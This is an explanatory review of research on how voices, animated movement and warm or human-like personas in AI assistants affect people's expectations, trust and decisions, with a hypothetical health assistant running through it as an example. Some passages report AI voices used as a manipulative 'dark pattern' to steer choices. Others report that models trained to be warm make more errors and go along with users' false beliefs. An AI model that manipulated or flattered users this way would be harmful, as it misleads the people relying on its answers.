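*Talking body* tested combinations of body and voice. The researchers recruited 800 people to watch a three-minute video of a travel assistant called Otto planning a holiday with a user. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot with lights for eyes and mouth, and spoke in one of four male voices: basic text-to-speech, a more advanced AI voice, a real person's voice, or a recording of that same person altered to sound robotic.

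Thirty-two participants commented that the last voice was unclear, weird or unpleasant. Nobody made such comments about the other three voices, so the researchers based their main conclusions on those.

Otto seemed more human-like and likeable with the AI voice or a real person's voice than with basic text-to-speech. The body mattered less, and unexpectedly, Otto seemed slightly more human-like as a speaker than as a robot. Neither voice nor body had a reliable effect on trust or on how intelligent Otto seemed.

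The researchers found no interaction between body and voice on any measure. If matching were essential, a human voice should have helped one body more than the other. This is some evidence against Moore's advice, but the researchers did not ask about eeriness. Clark, Ofemile and Cowan, in *Exploring verbal uncanny valley effects with vague language in computer speech*, describe two earlier experiments in which people found mismatched faces and voices eerier than matched ones. Otto also completed the booking in every video, so viewers had less reason to judge its intelligence by its voice.

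An assistant's wording can also clash with its voice. In two studies, Clark and colleagues had people build models by following a computer's spoken instructions, some of which contained softening words such as "just", "basically" and "more or less". In the first study, which used a fairly robotic synthetic voice, people found the direct instructions more authoritative and the softened ones insincere and badly suited to the voice. The second study added a professional actor's voice, which suited the softened language better, but some participants still objected that the speaker was "just a machine".

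Clark and colleagues call this a possible verbal uncanny valley. The synthetic voices date from 2014 and 2016, so the clash is probably weaker with current ones. But the comments about the actor suggest that better audio alone does not remove it, because people also have ideas about how a machine should talk. If the health assistant reports a pill count by saying "There are, sort of, fourteen", it might sound affected to callers. It can state its weakness directly by saying "I often miscount pills in photographs, so please check."

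### Do voices change what people decide?

A few studies have measured choices as well as ratings. Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, found that a synthetic voice's influence on people's decisions depended on how engaging and easy to understand it seemed and how well it suited the subject. They treat this as a potential "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users. A company could make its preferred option more attractive by having a more engaging voice describe it, without saying anything false.

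*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) extends this work to synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. The characteristics of the voice again changed users' choices. The main study had only 36 participants, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

The best voice for an assistant may depend on what the listener has to do, and it isn't necessarily human-like. In *The Impact of Verbalized AI on Human Cognition and Decision-Making*, Lunina, Choi and Pee (2025) had people use a driving simulator with AI instructors whose voices were male or female and robotic or human-like. They recommend human-like male voices for tasks that need deep understanding and robotic female voices for quick responses. The broader idea of matching voice to task is more useful than this specific rule, which designers should be wary of because it comes from one simulator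 study and, in particular, could reinforce stereotypes about men and women.

Speech may also affect decisions regardless of how the voice sounds. Munz writes in *When Voice Guides Our Choice* that recommendations often influence people more when heard than when read, but that listening can make it harder to use important information that is difficult to evaluate. For example, a caller who hears about three painkillers has to remember the first one's side effects while listening to the third's. Munz concludes that it is sometimes better to put the information in writing.

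There is also some evidence that speech can help a machine keep people's trust after it makes a mistake. *Talking body* describes an earlier study in which people rated a silent robot as less trustworthy when it failed, but rated a speaking robot about as trustworthy when it failed as when it behaved perfectly. If the same is true of assistants that speak, users may not lower their expectations even when they notice a mistake. None of these studies counted how many right and wrong answers people accepted from different voices, so they show that a voice can influence people but not whether it makes them worse at judging when to rely on an assistant.

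### Should AI speech sound robotic?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan want people to be able to hear that a speaker is a machine. In Schneier on Security's *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), they propose that all talking AIs and robots use a ring modulator, the device that gave the Daleks in *Doctor Who* their voices. It multiplies the voice by a low, steady tone. A simple version is

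y(t) = x(t) × [1 − m + m sin(2πft)],

where x is the original voice, y is the result, t is time, f is the frequency of the tone and m is the strength of the effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a frequency of 30 to 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20%. At 30 hertz, a part of the voice at 200 hertz gains two quieter companions at 170 and 230 hertz, which make it sound rough and metallic.

Someone who hears only part of a conversation can miss a spoken label. The modulator works in any language, in real time, and even on a one-second clip. Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers will ignore the rule, but expect most AI speech to come from large companies that could follow it.

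Those companies have so far preferred marks that people can't hear. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to all audio from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and OpenAI began adding it to supported GPT-Live audio in July 2026. Someone with the right software can check a recording for the watermark, but it doesn't help a person answering the phone.

An audible effect on the voice would show listeners only that the speaker is a machine. This is useful on a call, where they might otherwise believe a person is speaking, but adds little for someone who has just opened ChatGPT. Like an eerie face, the effect is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show where the machine makes mistakes.

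A robotic voice could even raise some expectations, since people in the trivia experiment expected an AI to outscore a named person. Callers who hear one might trust the assistant's pill count as readily as its arithmetic.

Schneier and Raghavan write that the ring modulator does not affect intelligibility, but several people who listened to their samples on Schneier's blog disagreed. One, who had some hearing loss, found the last sample almost too garbled to understand. Another found the modulation painful through headphones. A third warned that ring modulators make speech more tiring to follow and could make it nearly impossible for some people with hearing problems to understand. These few volunteers are not a representative sample, and the last recording used a strength of 40%, twice the proposed minimum. Still, the proposal needs testing with people who have hearing loss before anyone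 makes it a standard.

Several commenters also said the samples sounded like compressed audio or a bad connection, not a robot. Listeners who make that mistake would put up with the distortion without realizing that the voice belongs to a machine. *Talking body* offers a rough comparison, because its fourth voice was also a human recording with added robotic effects. People liked it less than the basic text-to-speech voice and felt less safe with it. Its effects were probably harsher than those of a gentle ring modulator, so the result is a reason to choose the settings carefully but doesn't show that the idea is bad.

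Commenters suggested other ways to show that a voice belongs to a machine. One was to forbid AI voices to say "I", but in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, replacing "I" with "the system" did not make the system seem less human-like. Another was a flatter, less expressive voice, which would be easier to listen to but could pass for a bored person. A third was an opening statement such as "I'm a bot, not a person." Callers who miss the statement won't know they are talking to a machine, but the rest of the call will be easy to hear. For a health line that clarity probably matters more, since mishearing "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty" is more dangerous than taking a few seconds to realise that the speaker is a machine.

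## What can animators teach designers about showing a machine's limits?

Dr Hale's face, title and voice stay the same whether her answer is right or wrong. Movement can change from one answer to the next, so it could show users which answers to check. Animators know how to make a drawing or a desk lamp look as if it is thinking, and roboticists have borrowed their techniques to make machines easier to understand. These techniques also make a machine seem alive, which may lead people to expect too much of it.

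### The principles of animation

Disney animators Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston set out twelve principles of animation in their 1981 book *The Illusion of Life*. The studio's artists had kept the methods that "seemed to produce a predictable result" and taught them to newcomers. Nobody had verified the methods scientifically, as Schulz, Torresen and Herstad note in *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), but they had worked in films that millions of people watched. Five of the twelve principles matter most for showing a machine's limits.

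Anticipation is a small movement that prepares viewers for a larger one, such as drawing back an arm before throwing a ball. *Nutty-Based Robot Animation* (Ribeiro and Paiva, 2019) gives the simple example of an object that turns about 10 degrees one way before turning 90 degrees the other.

Staging means presenting an action so clearly that viewers could follow it in silhouette. Ribeiro and Paiva rename this principle "intention" for robots. A robot about to pick up a teapot should look at the teapot before it crouches, so that people know why it is crouching.

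Timing covers the speed of movements and the pauses between them. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) quotes Pixar's John Lasseter on a character who wants to snatch cheese from a mousetrap. The character's eyes go to the cheese well before the hand does, because reaching for it is a big decision.

Exaggeration makes an action or feeling bigger than it would be in real life so that viewers don't miss it. Appeal makes a character engaging, whether the audience likes or despises it. Robot makers have hired animators partly for their skill at this. In *Good Robot, Bad Robot*, Weymouth gives the example of the toy company Anki, which employed a Pixar animator to help create its palm-sized robot Cozmo.

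The health assistant could use all five when someone uploads a photograph of a pill tray. The uses in the table are hypothetical.

| Principle | Possible use in the health assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Anticipation | The icon turns towards the photograph before the count appears, so the user knows the number comes from the picture |
| Timing | The icon pauses for longer before an uncertain count |
| Staging | The screen enlarges the corner where two pills overlap |
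| Exaggeration | The pause before an uncertain count is long enough that nobody could miss it |
| Appeal | The icon is pleasant to look at, so the user keeps watching it |

Appeal is the only one of the five that can't show whether a count is doubtful or reliable, because a charming icon is just as charming when the count is wrong.

An animation can only show uncertainty that the system has detected. The assistant could count the pills several times and compare the results. This would probably catch some errors, since the stronger models in *Humanity's First Exam* mostly failed on some versions of a question and not others. It would miss any mistake the model makes every time.

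### What happened when researchers animated robots

Schulz and colleagues searched two databases in June 2018 for studies in which people watched or met a robot that used animation techniques. Of the 106 articles they found, 27 qualified. These studies had at least 1,180 participants in total.

Researchers had paid little attention to the principles that seem most useful for showing limits. Eight studies used secondary action, a small extra movement, such as raised eyebrows, that supports the main one. Only two used anticipation, and only two used exaggeration. The reviewers counted none that used timing, staging or appeal, although timing was an important part of the experiment by Takayama and colleagues.

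Schulz and colleagues conclude that animation generally helps people understand what a robot is doing and makes the robot more appealing. In one study, exaggerated gestures made it easier to tell where a storytelling robot was looking, and people remembered those parts of the story better. In another, a snake-like robot's movements showed players of a word game how close their guess was to the right answer. This is a good model for an assistant because the movements gave players information they needed for their next decision.

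The evidence is limited because almost all the studies took place in a laboratory, and the review excluded those that tested only on-screen characters. The studies most often measured whether people could identify a robot's apparent emotion and what they thought of its qualities. The reviewers list no outcome that measures whether people accepted wrong advice.

Takayama and colleagues ran the largest study in the review. They wanted to solve a practical problem with the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, which stood still while it planned a movement and then started suddenly. Even robotics researchers sometimes thought the robot was idle while it was planning, and its arms narrowly missed them when it moved.

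Dooley, who worked at Pixar, animated a PR2 robot doing four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, showing a person into a room and asking someone to plug it in. In an online study, 273 people each watched two successes and two failures. For some viewers, the robot showed forethought, for example by looking around the door handle and scratching its head before reaching for the handle. For some, it reacted to the outcome, rolling away briskly after a success or slumping off slowly after a failure.

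| Comparison | Rating (1 to 7) | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | How sure viewers were of what the robot was trying to do | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Forethought | Appeal | 4.27 | 4.83 |
| Forethought | Approachability | 4.54 | 5.05 |
| Reaction to the outcome | Competence and intelligence | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Success at the task | Competence and intelligence | 3.86 | 4.74 |

When the robot showed forethought, viewers were more confident that they understood it, but they were not reliably more accurate. Their accuracy depended much more on the task, ranging from 84% for opening the door to 29% for showing someone into a room. The scoring was crude, since an answer counted as correct only if it contained one of two chosen verbs, such as "direct" or "greet". The scenes were also very simple, so viewers may not have needed the extra help. Still, the result is a warning for designers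 who judge an animation by asking users whether they understand it.

The last two rows are more worrying. Reacting to the outcome raised the robot's perceived competence and intelligence about as much as succeeding did. Takayama and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a robot that acknowledges a failure can limit the damage to its reputation. But it could also lead users to expect too much of the robot, since looking disappointed after a failed delivery doesn't make it any better at delivering drinks.

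### Motion that shows what a robot can't do

When a robot fails, people often can't tell what it was trying to do. If its hand stops on a cup, the robot might be unable to lift the cup, waiting for permission or out of battery. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed a way for a robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't.

Their method assumes that the robot's hand is stuck. It looks for a movement of the elbow, shoulder and base that resembles what the hand would have done if the task had been possible. When a cup is too heavy, for example, the elbow rises while the hand stays on the cup. Leaving out a constant factor, the method scores the movement of each body part as

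score = d × (cos θ)^k,

where d is how far the part moves, θ is the angle between its movement and the one the hand should have made, and k sets how much direction matters compared with distance. Suppose the elbow could move either 20 centimetres at 45 degrees from vertical or 12 centimetres straight up. With k at 1, the diagonal movement wins by 14.1 to 12. With k at 3, the value that Kwon and colleagues used for all their tasks, the vertical movement wins by 12 to 7.1. It is smaller but looks more like lifting. The method also penalises jerky movements and rules out collisions.

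Two preliminary studies with 60 people each helped set the timing. Viewers preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and three attempts were clearer than one.

In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated PR2 fail at one of five tasks, such as lifting a heavy cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new motion, and the others saw the robot repeatedly reach the point of failure and back away. Of those who saw the new motion, 95% picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% of the others. They also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five options, with an average rank of 1.98 compared with 3.02.

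This is better evidence of understanding than the forethought result, because viewers gave more correct answers and didn't just feel surer. Kwon and colleagues also hoped people would form a more accurate idea of what the robot could do in other tasks, but they did not test this.

Participants then compared the two versions of the robot and thought the one with the new motion was more trustworthy, a better teammate and more like an animated character, although both had failed at the same task. Some extra trust may be reasonable, since people can work more easily with a machine whose failures they understand. But when the robot raises its elbow, it is acting out an attempt that its software has already predicted will fail, rather than straining.

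Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover failures of perception. A robot can detect that a door handle won't turn, but a language model that has missed a pill in a photograph may have no sign of the error, so the pill count needs a different kind of signal.

### Apple's expressive lamp

A machine doesn't need a human shape to use these techniques. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, describe a robotic lamp that they built at Apple, inspired by the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* It has a jointed arm, and a head that contains a light, a projector and a camera. They describe the aim of its movements as maximising

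F + γE,

where F is how well a movement does the job, E is how well it expresses things such as attention or intention, and γ is the weight given to expression. At γ = 0, the lamp takes the most direct route. At higher values it might look at a book before moving towards it.

Twenty-one people from Hu and colleagues' own organisation watched videos of the lamp doing six tasks with and without expressive movement. The expressive version averaged 56 out of 100 across six ratings, compared with 29 for the functional one. The gain was clearest in how much character the lamp seemed to have, followed by how human-like it seemed, and least clear in how intelligent it seemed.

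In one task, a user told the lamp to point at something out of reach. The functional version moved as far as it could and then reported the error aloud. The expressive version first paused, then stretched, looked back at the user and shook its head before speaking. For this task, expressive movement did not reliably make the lamp seem more intelligent or engaging, though a study this small could easily miss a difference.

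Opinions of the performance varied. One participant saw "a resilient spirit", while another thought the lamp's attempt to gain momentum seemed fake. A third warned that the display might be fine the first time but that people would grow impatient with it. One viewer said even the functional version "seemed to struggle", so the lamp's failure was partly apparent without any acting. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the extra movement helped people understand why the lamp had failed.

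Another participant, who thought the lamp had no camera in its head, complained that it pretended to look at some notes. The lamp did have one there, but the researchers had recorded all its movements in advance, so the participant was largely right that it was pretending.

### From Clippy to Mico

Microsoft has put animated characters into its products for about three decades. The best known is Clippy, the Office Assistant, a paper clip with eyes that offered unrequested help in programs such as Word. According to Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, an insider's account, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, two researchers behind the theory that people treat computers as social actors, wrote a paper on "seductive interfaces" with a Microsoft programme manager in 1994 and later advised the company on Office.

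A character that interrupts someone's work to offer help implies that it has understood what they are doing. Clippy often hadn't, which may be one reason it annoyed people more than a badly timed tip in a plain box would have. *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz's Stanford thesis, combined interviews with Word users and an experiment. Swartz found that people's responses could be affected by a helper's label, appearance and behaviour, such as whether it followed social etiquette or told jokes. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes the thesis's verdict that Clippy was "almost a textbook case" of how not to design such a character.

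In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Mico to accompany voice conversations with its assistant Copilot. Newsday (2025) described Mico as a floating cartoon face shaped like a blob or flame. In its launch announcement, Microsoft called Mico "expressive, customizable, and warm" and said it changed colour to reflect the user's interactions. According to ITdaily's *Microsoft Copilot Gives Birth to Clippy’s Baby*, Mico would look sad if a user told a sad story.

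People have no strong expectations of a blob, so Mico's shape suggested little about what Copilot could do. Its behaviour, however, implied that Copilot was listening and could recognise how the user felt. The announcement doesn't mention an expression for uncertainty or a colour for answers the user should check.

Microsoft began removing the character Mico from Copilot's voice mode in August 2026. *Farewell, Mico* (Bishop, 2026) places it on a long list of Microsoft characters that didn't last, including Clippy, Cortana (a voice assistant) and Bob (a 1990s interface with cartoon guides). But Microsoft kept Mico as a tutor in the Learn Live feature. Its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that tutoring gives the character "more to react to and teach through", and doesn't give figures for how many people used Mico or what they thought of it. The removal is therefore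 only weak evidence that users disliked Mico, and it doesn't show whether Mico misled them.

The new role of tutor may raise expectations more than the old one did, because people expect a tutor to know the subject and to notice when a student is confused. If Mico nods at a wrong answer, a student could take the nod as confirmation.

### When does movement give users information?

A movement is informative if it depends on something about the system that would help the user decide what to do. Otherwise it is decorative, however lifelike it looks. Mico's sad face depended on the user's story, not on the quality of Copilot's answer. A pulsing light that means "working" helps users decide whether to wait, but not whether to believe the result.

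A hesitating icon could be either. In an invented example, the health assistant again gets 80 of 100 answers right, and its icon hesitates before 20 of the 100. Users reject those 20 and accept the rest.

| What makes the icon hesitate | Wrong answers marked (of 20) | Right answers marked (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted | Sound decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 4 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
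| A weak check for errors | 8 | 12 | 12 | 76 |
| A good check for errors | 14 | 6 | 6 | 88 |

The animation could look the same in all three cases. Users who accepted every answer would make 80 correct decisions, so hesitation helps only if more than half of the answers it marks are wrong. A smaller share would be enough if users checked the marked answers instead of rejecting them, since recounting a tray of pills takes only a few seconds.

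Even the good check misses six errors. Users who have learned that the icon hesitates over doubtful answers may assume that any answer given without hesitation is correct, and stop looking for mistakes they would otherwise have found. With the weak check, users accept 12 wrong answers, as many as Dr Hale's users did with no signal.

If a designer adds a pause to every answer to make the assistant seem careful, the pauses waste users' time and can no longer signal which answers are doubtful. This also falls short of the honest design that Malle and colleagues endorse, because it suggests checking that hasn't taken place.

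### Can a machine be readable without seeming alive?

People can still see a mind in a character when its design is abstract. In a 1944 study that Schulz and colleagues describe, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Most described it as a story and gave the shapes personalities. Later research found that even a single particle can seem alive if it speeds up along a path.

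The robot experiments are consistent with this. The more expressive PR2s seemed smarter or more like animated characters, and people often compared the expressive lamp to a puppy or a child. None of these studies measured perceived agency separately, but a robot that seems to think before acting probably also seems to plan.

Some of that impression can be accurate. The PR2 plans its movements, so a gesture that shows it is planning corrects the belief that it is idle. A robot that detects its own failures is more capable in one useful way than a robot that can't, so people who think it is smarter when it slumps are partly right. They are wrong if an animator scripted the slump, or if they conclude that the robot minds failing. The conflict between readability and the impression of life is therefore weakest when a real internal state drives the movement.

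Even an icon that hesitates at the right moments can mislead users. It suggests that the assistant is generally aware of its limits, when the software may only have compared several pill counts. Users could reasonably expect it to hesitate before a dangerous drug combination too, but the assistant has no such check for drug combinations. People make the same kind of inference when a robot greets them and they assume it can hold a conversation.

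For some tasks, a designer can use staging without a character. The health assistant could put a numbered dot on each pill it has counted in the photograph. The dots wouldn't suggest effort or doubt, but anyone who saw a pill without one would know the total was wrong, even if the assistant had detected no problem. They wouldn't help a user check whether two medicines clash, because the answer isn't visible in a picture.

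## Do human-like cues make people trust an AI assistant more?

Early experiments with cars and robots mostly found that human-like cues raise trust, but a much larger experiment with a modern chatbot found no overall effect. Companies often give an assistant a first name, a face or a friendly manner in the hope that people will trust it, while critics worry that people will trust it too much. Both assume that these cues raise trust.

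### A talking car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports one of the early experiments. A hundred people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, and others had a car that could control its own steering and speed. For some of the people with the self-driving car, the researchers named the car Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice. The voice used roughly the same script that the experimenter read aloud to people whose car had no voice.

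Near the end of the drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. The researchers had made this crash almost impossible to avoid and used it as a behavioural test of trust. They assumed that people who trusted the car would stay calmer, so they recorded changes in heart rate and asked students to rate from video how startled each driver looked. The table compares Iris with the same self-driving car without a name or voice.

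| Measure | Effect of the name, gender and voice (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| How well the car seemed to think, sense and plan | 0.65 higher |
| Calmness in the crash | 0.68 higher |
| Trust reported in a questionnaire | No reliable difference |
| Liking | No reliable difference |
| Blame for the crash | 0.44 lower |

Calmness is an indirect measure of trust. Heart rate and startle were only weakly correlated (0.28), and a voice might soothe people without making them think the car drives well. The car also never made a mistake of its own, so the experiment didn't test whether a name and voice lead to overtrust. The questions about the car's mind included how smart it was and how well it could plan a route, so people may have seen Iris mainly as a better driver and less as a person.

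A 2021 meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues pooled 78 robot studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium-sized benefit on average, but the benefit was consistent only for social robots and did not extend to task performance. *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that the effect of human-like design on customers' intention to use a robot depended on the type of service and the robot's apparent gender.

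Klein's *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) is a meta-analysis on text chatbots, but it covers more than trust.

### A chatbot experiment across cultures

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with 3,500 people from ten countries. Participants chatted in their own language with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about everyday topics such as food. They all knew they were talking to a chatbot.

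In the first study, 1,100 people from all ten countries chatted with the same chatbot persona. After about four minutes of conversation, 68% of them rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like. The second study used two sets of cues to vary the persona, with 400 people each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

| | Less human-like version | More human-like version |
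| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Robot emoji, quick and steady replies, neutral tone | Human emoji, a name such as Alex, varying delays and reply lengths, informal tone with emojis |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

Each participant saw one of four versions of the chatbot, with or without the design cues and with or without the sociable manner. Those who saw the version with both rated it 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than those who saw the version with neither. The design cues alone added 0.20 points and the sociable manner alone added 0.18, so the effects were roughly additive. Neither reliably made the chatbot seem more competent, intelligent or conscious.

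People also engaged more with the most human-like version, by 0.25 standard deviations. The paper's text describes this measure as the number of messages, but a figure caption describes it as their average length. This version also wrote more, although the researchers hadn't told it to, so participants may partly have been responding to its longer messages.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust through behaviour, using a game with a real incentive in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The amounts given to the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. The study was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Trust reported in questionnaires did not rise overall either.

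The researchers suggest that trust stayed the same because the chatbot didn't seem more capable or more in agreement with users' goals. This could also explain the result for Iris, whose name and voice did make the car seem smarter. It also fits the vaccine-discussion experiment by Mao and colleagues, where most aspects of trust were more closely associated with perceived intelligence than with seeming person-like. If so, a human-like cue raises trust mainly when it makes an assistant seem more able.

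However, a trust game mostly measures whether players expect their partner to treat them fairly. Someone could expect the health assistant to be fair and still doubt its pill count, or the reverse. So although the result is good evidence that a friendlier chatbot did not get more points, it is weak evidence about whether people would accept more of its answers.

The study also covered only text, one model and a single short session on topics where little could go wrong. The researchers say that people seeking medical or financial advice might react differently, and that a voice or a body might have stronger effects. They conclude that human-like features could improve everyday, lower-risk uses of chatbots. Three of the four researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot, and the fourth did the work there. However, they have made the conversations public.

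Knowing that the partner was a machine may also have limited the effect. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in a text exchange meant to build closeness quickly, with replies written in advance by either people or a language model. The model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when they were labelled as human. The study measured closeness rather than trust, but it is a reason not to apply the trust-game result to a chatbot that passes as a person.

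### Brazil, Japan and the problem of small groups

On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the unaltered chatbot an average of 3.98, while those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave it 3.29. That 0.69-point gap is nearly twice the effect of adding all the human-like cues in the second study. Some of the gap could exist because survey respondents in some countries choose high numbers more readily than in others.

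When the researchers varied the chatbot's persona, Brazilian participants responded to the human-like cues by engaging more and reporting more trust. They were also more inclined to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend. Japanese participants who saw the human-like design without the warm manner were less inclined to use it again, less likely to see it as a friend and reported less trust.

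The Japanese result is surprising because Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had noted that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects might make people more open to human-like machines. They suggest that familiarity with such machines could instead raise expectations, which a chatbot with a name and a casual tone then violates by seeming fake. A simpler possibility is that emojis and informal language suited the conversation less well in Japanese than in Portuguese. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

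The study also cannot establish the country differences with much confidence. Each version had only about 100 users per country, which is usually enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations but not one of 0.2. The researchers also compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in each of six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. About five of these would be statistically significant by chance even if the persona had no effect. The researchers call the country results exploratory and acknowledge that groups of this size could miss small effects.

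Even the basic effect on how human-like the assistant seemed varied by country. The most human-like version had a statistically significant effect only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as reliable across all the countries. A company that tests a persona in one country should therefore test it again before using it in another, but these results are too uncertain to show what it should change.

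### Which cues affect trust?

Different human-like cues have quite different effects. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* tested several of them separately by instructing a chatbot to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each. The table shows how much ratings on seven-point scales rose from the minimal to the maximal version.

| Quality of the chatbot | Human-likeness | Trust |
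| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No reliable effect | +2.31 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.49 | No reliable effect |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. A chatbot told to be less competent presumably gave worse answers, so the comparison isn't entirely between personas. But it is encouraging that people's trust followed the quality of the answers much more than their friendliness.

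Almost all of the effect of warmth on trust came from the step between minimal and medium, so making a reasonably friendly assistant even warmer would add little trust. The two kinds of empathy also had different effects. If the same holds for the health assistant, "It sounds as if the new tablets worry you" might raise trust, while "I'm worried too" would only make it seem more human. However, most of the 115 participants were students, and they filled in questionnaires without having to act on any advice.

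Cues can also change one another's effects. In *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, nonverbal cues alone made a chatbot seem less human-like, but combining them with human-like wording or a human identity made it seem more human-like. A designer who tested each cue separately could therefore reject one that works well in combination, or keep one that doesn't.

Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Five studies, averaging 197 participants, examined human-like qualities and had conflicting results. One found that human-like explanations had no effect on trust. Another found that a mismatch between voice and appearance did not change trusting behaviour. In a third, warmth produced more trust than competence when the chatbot was human-like, but competence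 produced more when it was machine-like, perhaps because people hold each kind of character to a different standard.

Another study in the review complicates the idea that cues work through perceived competence. Describing the adviser as human-like affected whether people accepted its advice only when the researchers statistically controlled for how competent it seemed. In other words, the description made a difference among people who thought the adviser equally competent.

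Conversation may be more persuasive than any of these cues. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that conversations with a language model persuaded people substantially more than fixed hints did, and more than conversations with other people. If the model persuaded people by resembling a person, real people should have done at least as well. The model may have had other advantages, such as more arguments or faster replies, which would remain if Dr Hale's name and face were removed.

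Cues that aren't human-like can also raise trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research showing that links to sources can make people trust an answer more even when the sources give it little support. Users could therefore overtrust a plain assistant that lists links as much as a friendly one that doesn't.

### Does a warm manner stop people from checking?

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested what people do when they can easily look up an answer. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and three of the six answers were wrong.

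Roughly half of the participants saw neutral answers. The rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Participants could question the chatbot, click a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

Warmth had no reliable effect on whether people checked. Individual differences mattered more. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots in general were much less likely to use ordinary websites.

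But warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and warmth could have anywhere from almost no effect to nearly quadrupling the odds. Yazan and colleagues estimated the effect of warmth in nine statistical models, and the effect was statistically significant only in this one.

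When conflicting sources leave people unsure, a chatbot's warmth may influence them without their noticing. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions, and four of those saw it as a negative. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

Warmth also raised the odds of accepting right answers by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.1 for wrong answers, although the effect on right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. The data therefore give little reason to think that warmth works specifically on wrong answers, and it may just make people more likely to agree with the assistant.

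Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is right. The assistant in the experiment was right half the time, much less often than the health assistant. The next table applies both estimated effects of warmth to the first section's invented figures for the robot icon. Its last column also allows for the possibility that a warm model gives worse answers.

| | Neutral manner | Warm manner, same answers | Warm manner, less accurate model |
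| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers given (of 100) | 80 | 80 | 73 |
| Right answers accepted | 61 | 69 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Sound decisions in all | 73 | 77 | 74 |

When the answers are the same, warmth leads users to accept eight more right ones and about four more wrong ones. This trade-off is much like the earlier one between Dr Hale and the robot icon.

The last column is based on *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), in which models trained to be warm had error rates 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals on ordinary test questions. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when they also expressed emotion, as a frightened patient might who wrongly believes that two medicines are safe together. Yazan and colleagues prevented this loss of accuracy by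 fixing the answers in advance, but a company that trains a model to be friendly may not avoid it. In the invented example, users of the less accurate warm model accept twice as many wrong answers as users of the neutral one, and make almost the same number of sound decisions.

In the experiment, how difficult people thought a question was for the chatbot had the strongest influence on whether they agreed with its answer, stronger than the chatbot's warmth. Those who thought the question too difficult were much more likely to reject the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and were slightly less accurate on balance. So people had beliefs about where the chatbot would fail, but those beliefs weren't very accurate. However, participants were asked about difficulty after each answer, so some may have rated a question as difficult because they had just caught an error.

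### What people say and what they do

Of the 33 studies in the review by Abramson and colleagues, 24 (73%) measured trust only with questionnaires, close to the 70% that an earlier review found for 2011 to 2021. Seven combined questionnaires with other methods, and two used only behaviour. Twelve of the 33 did not define trust.

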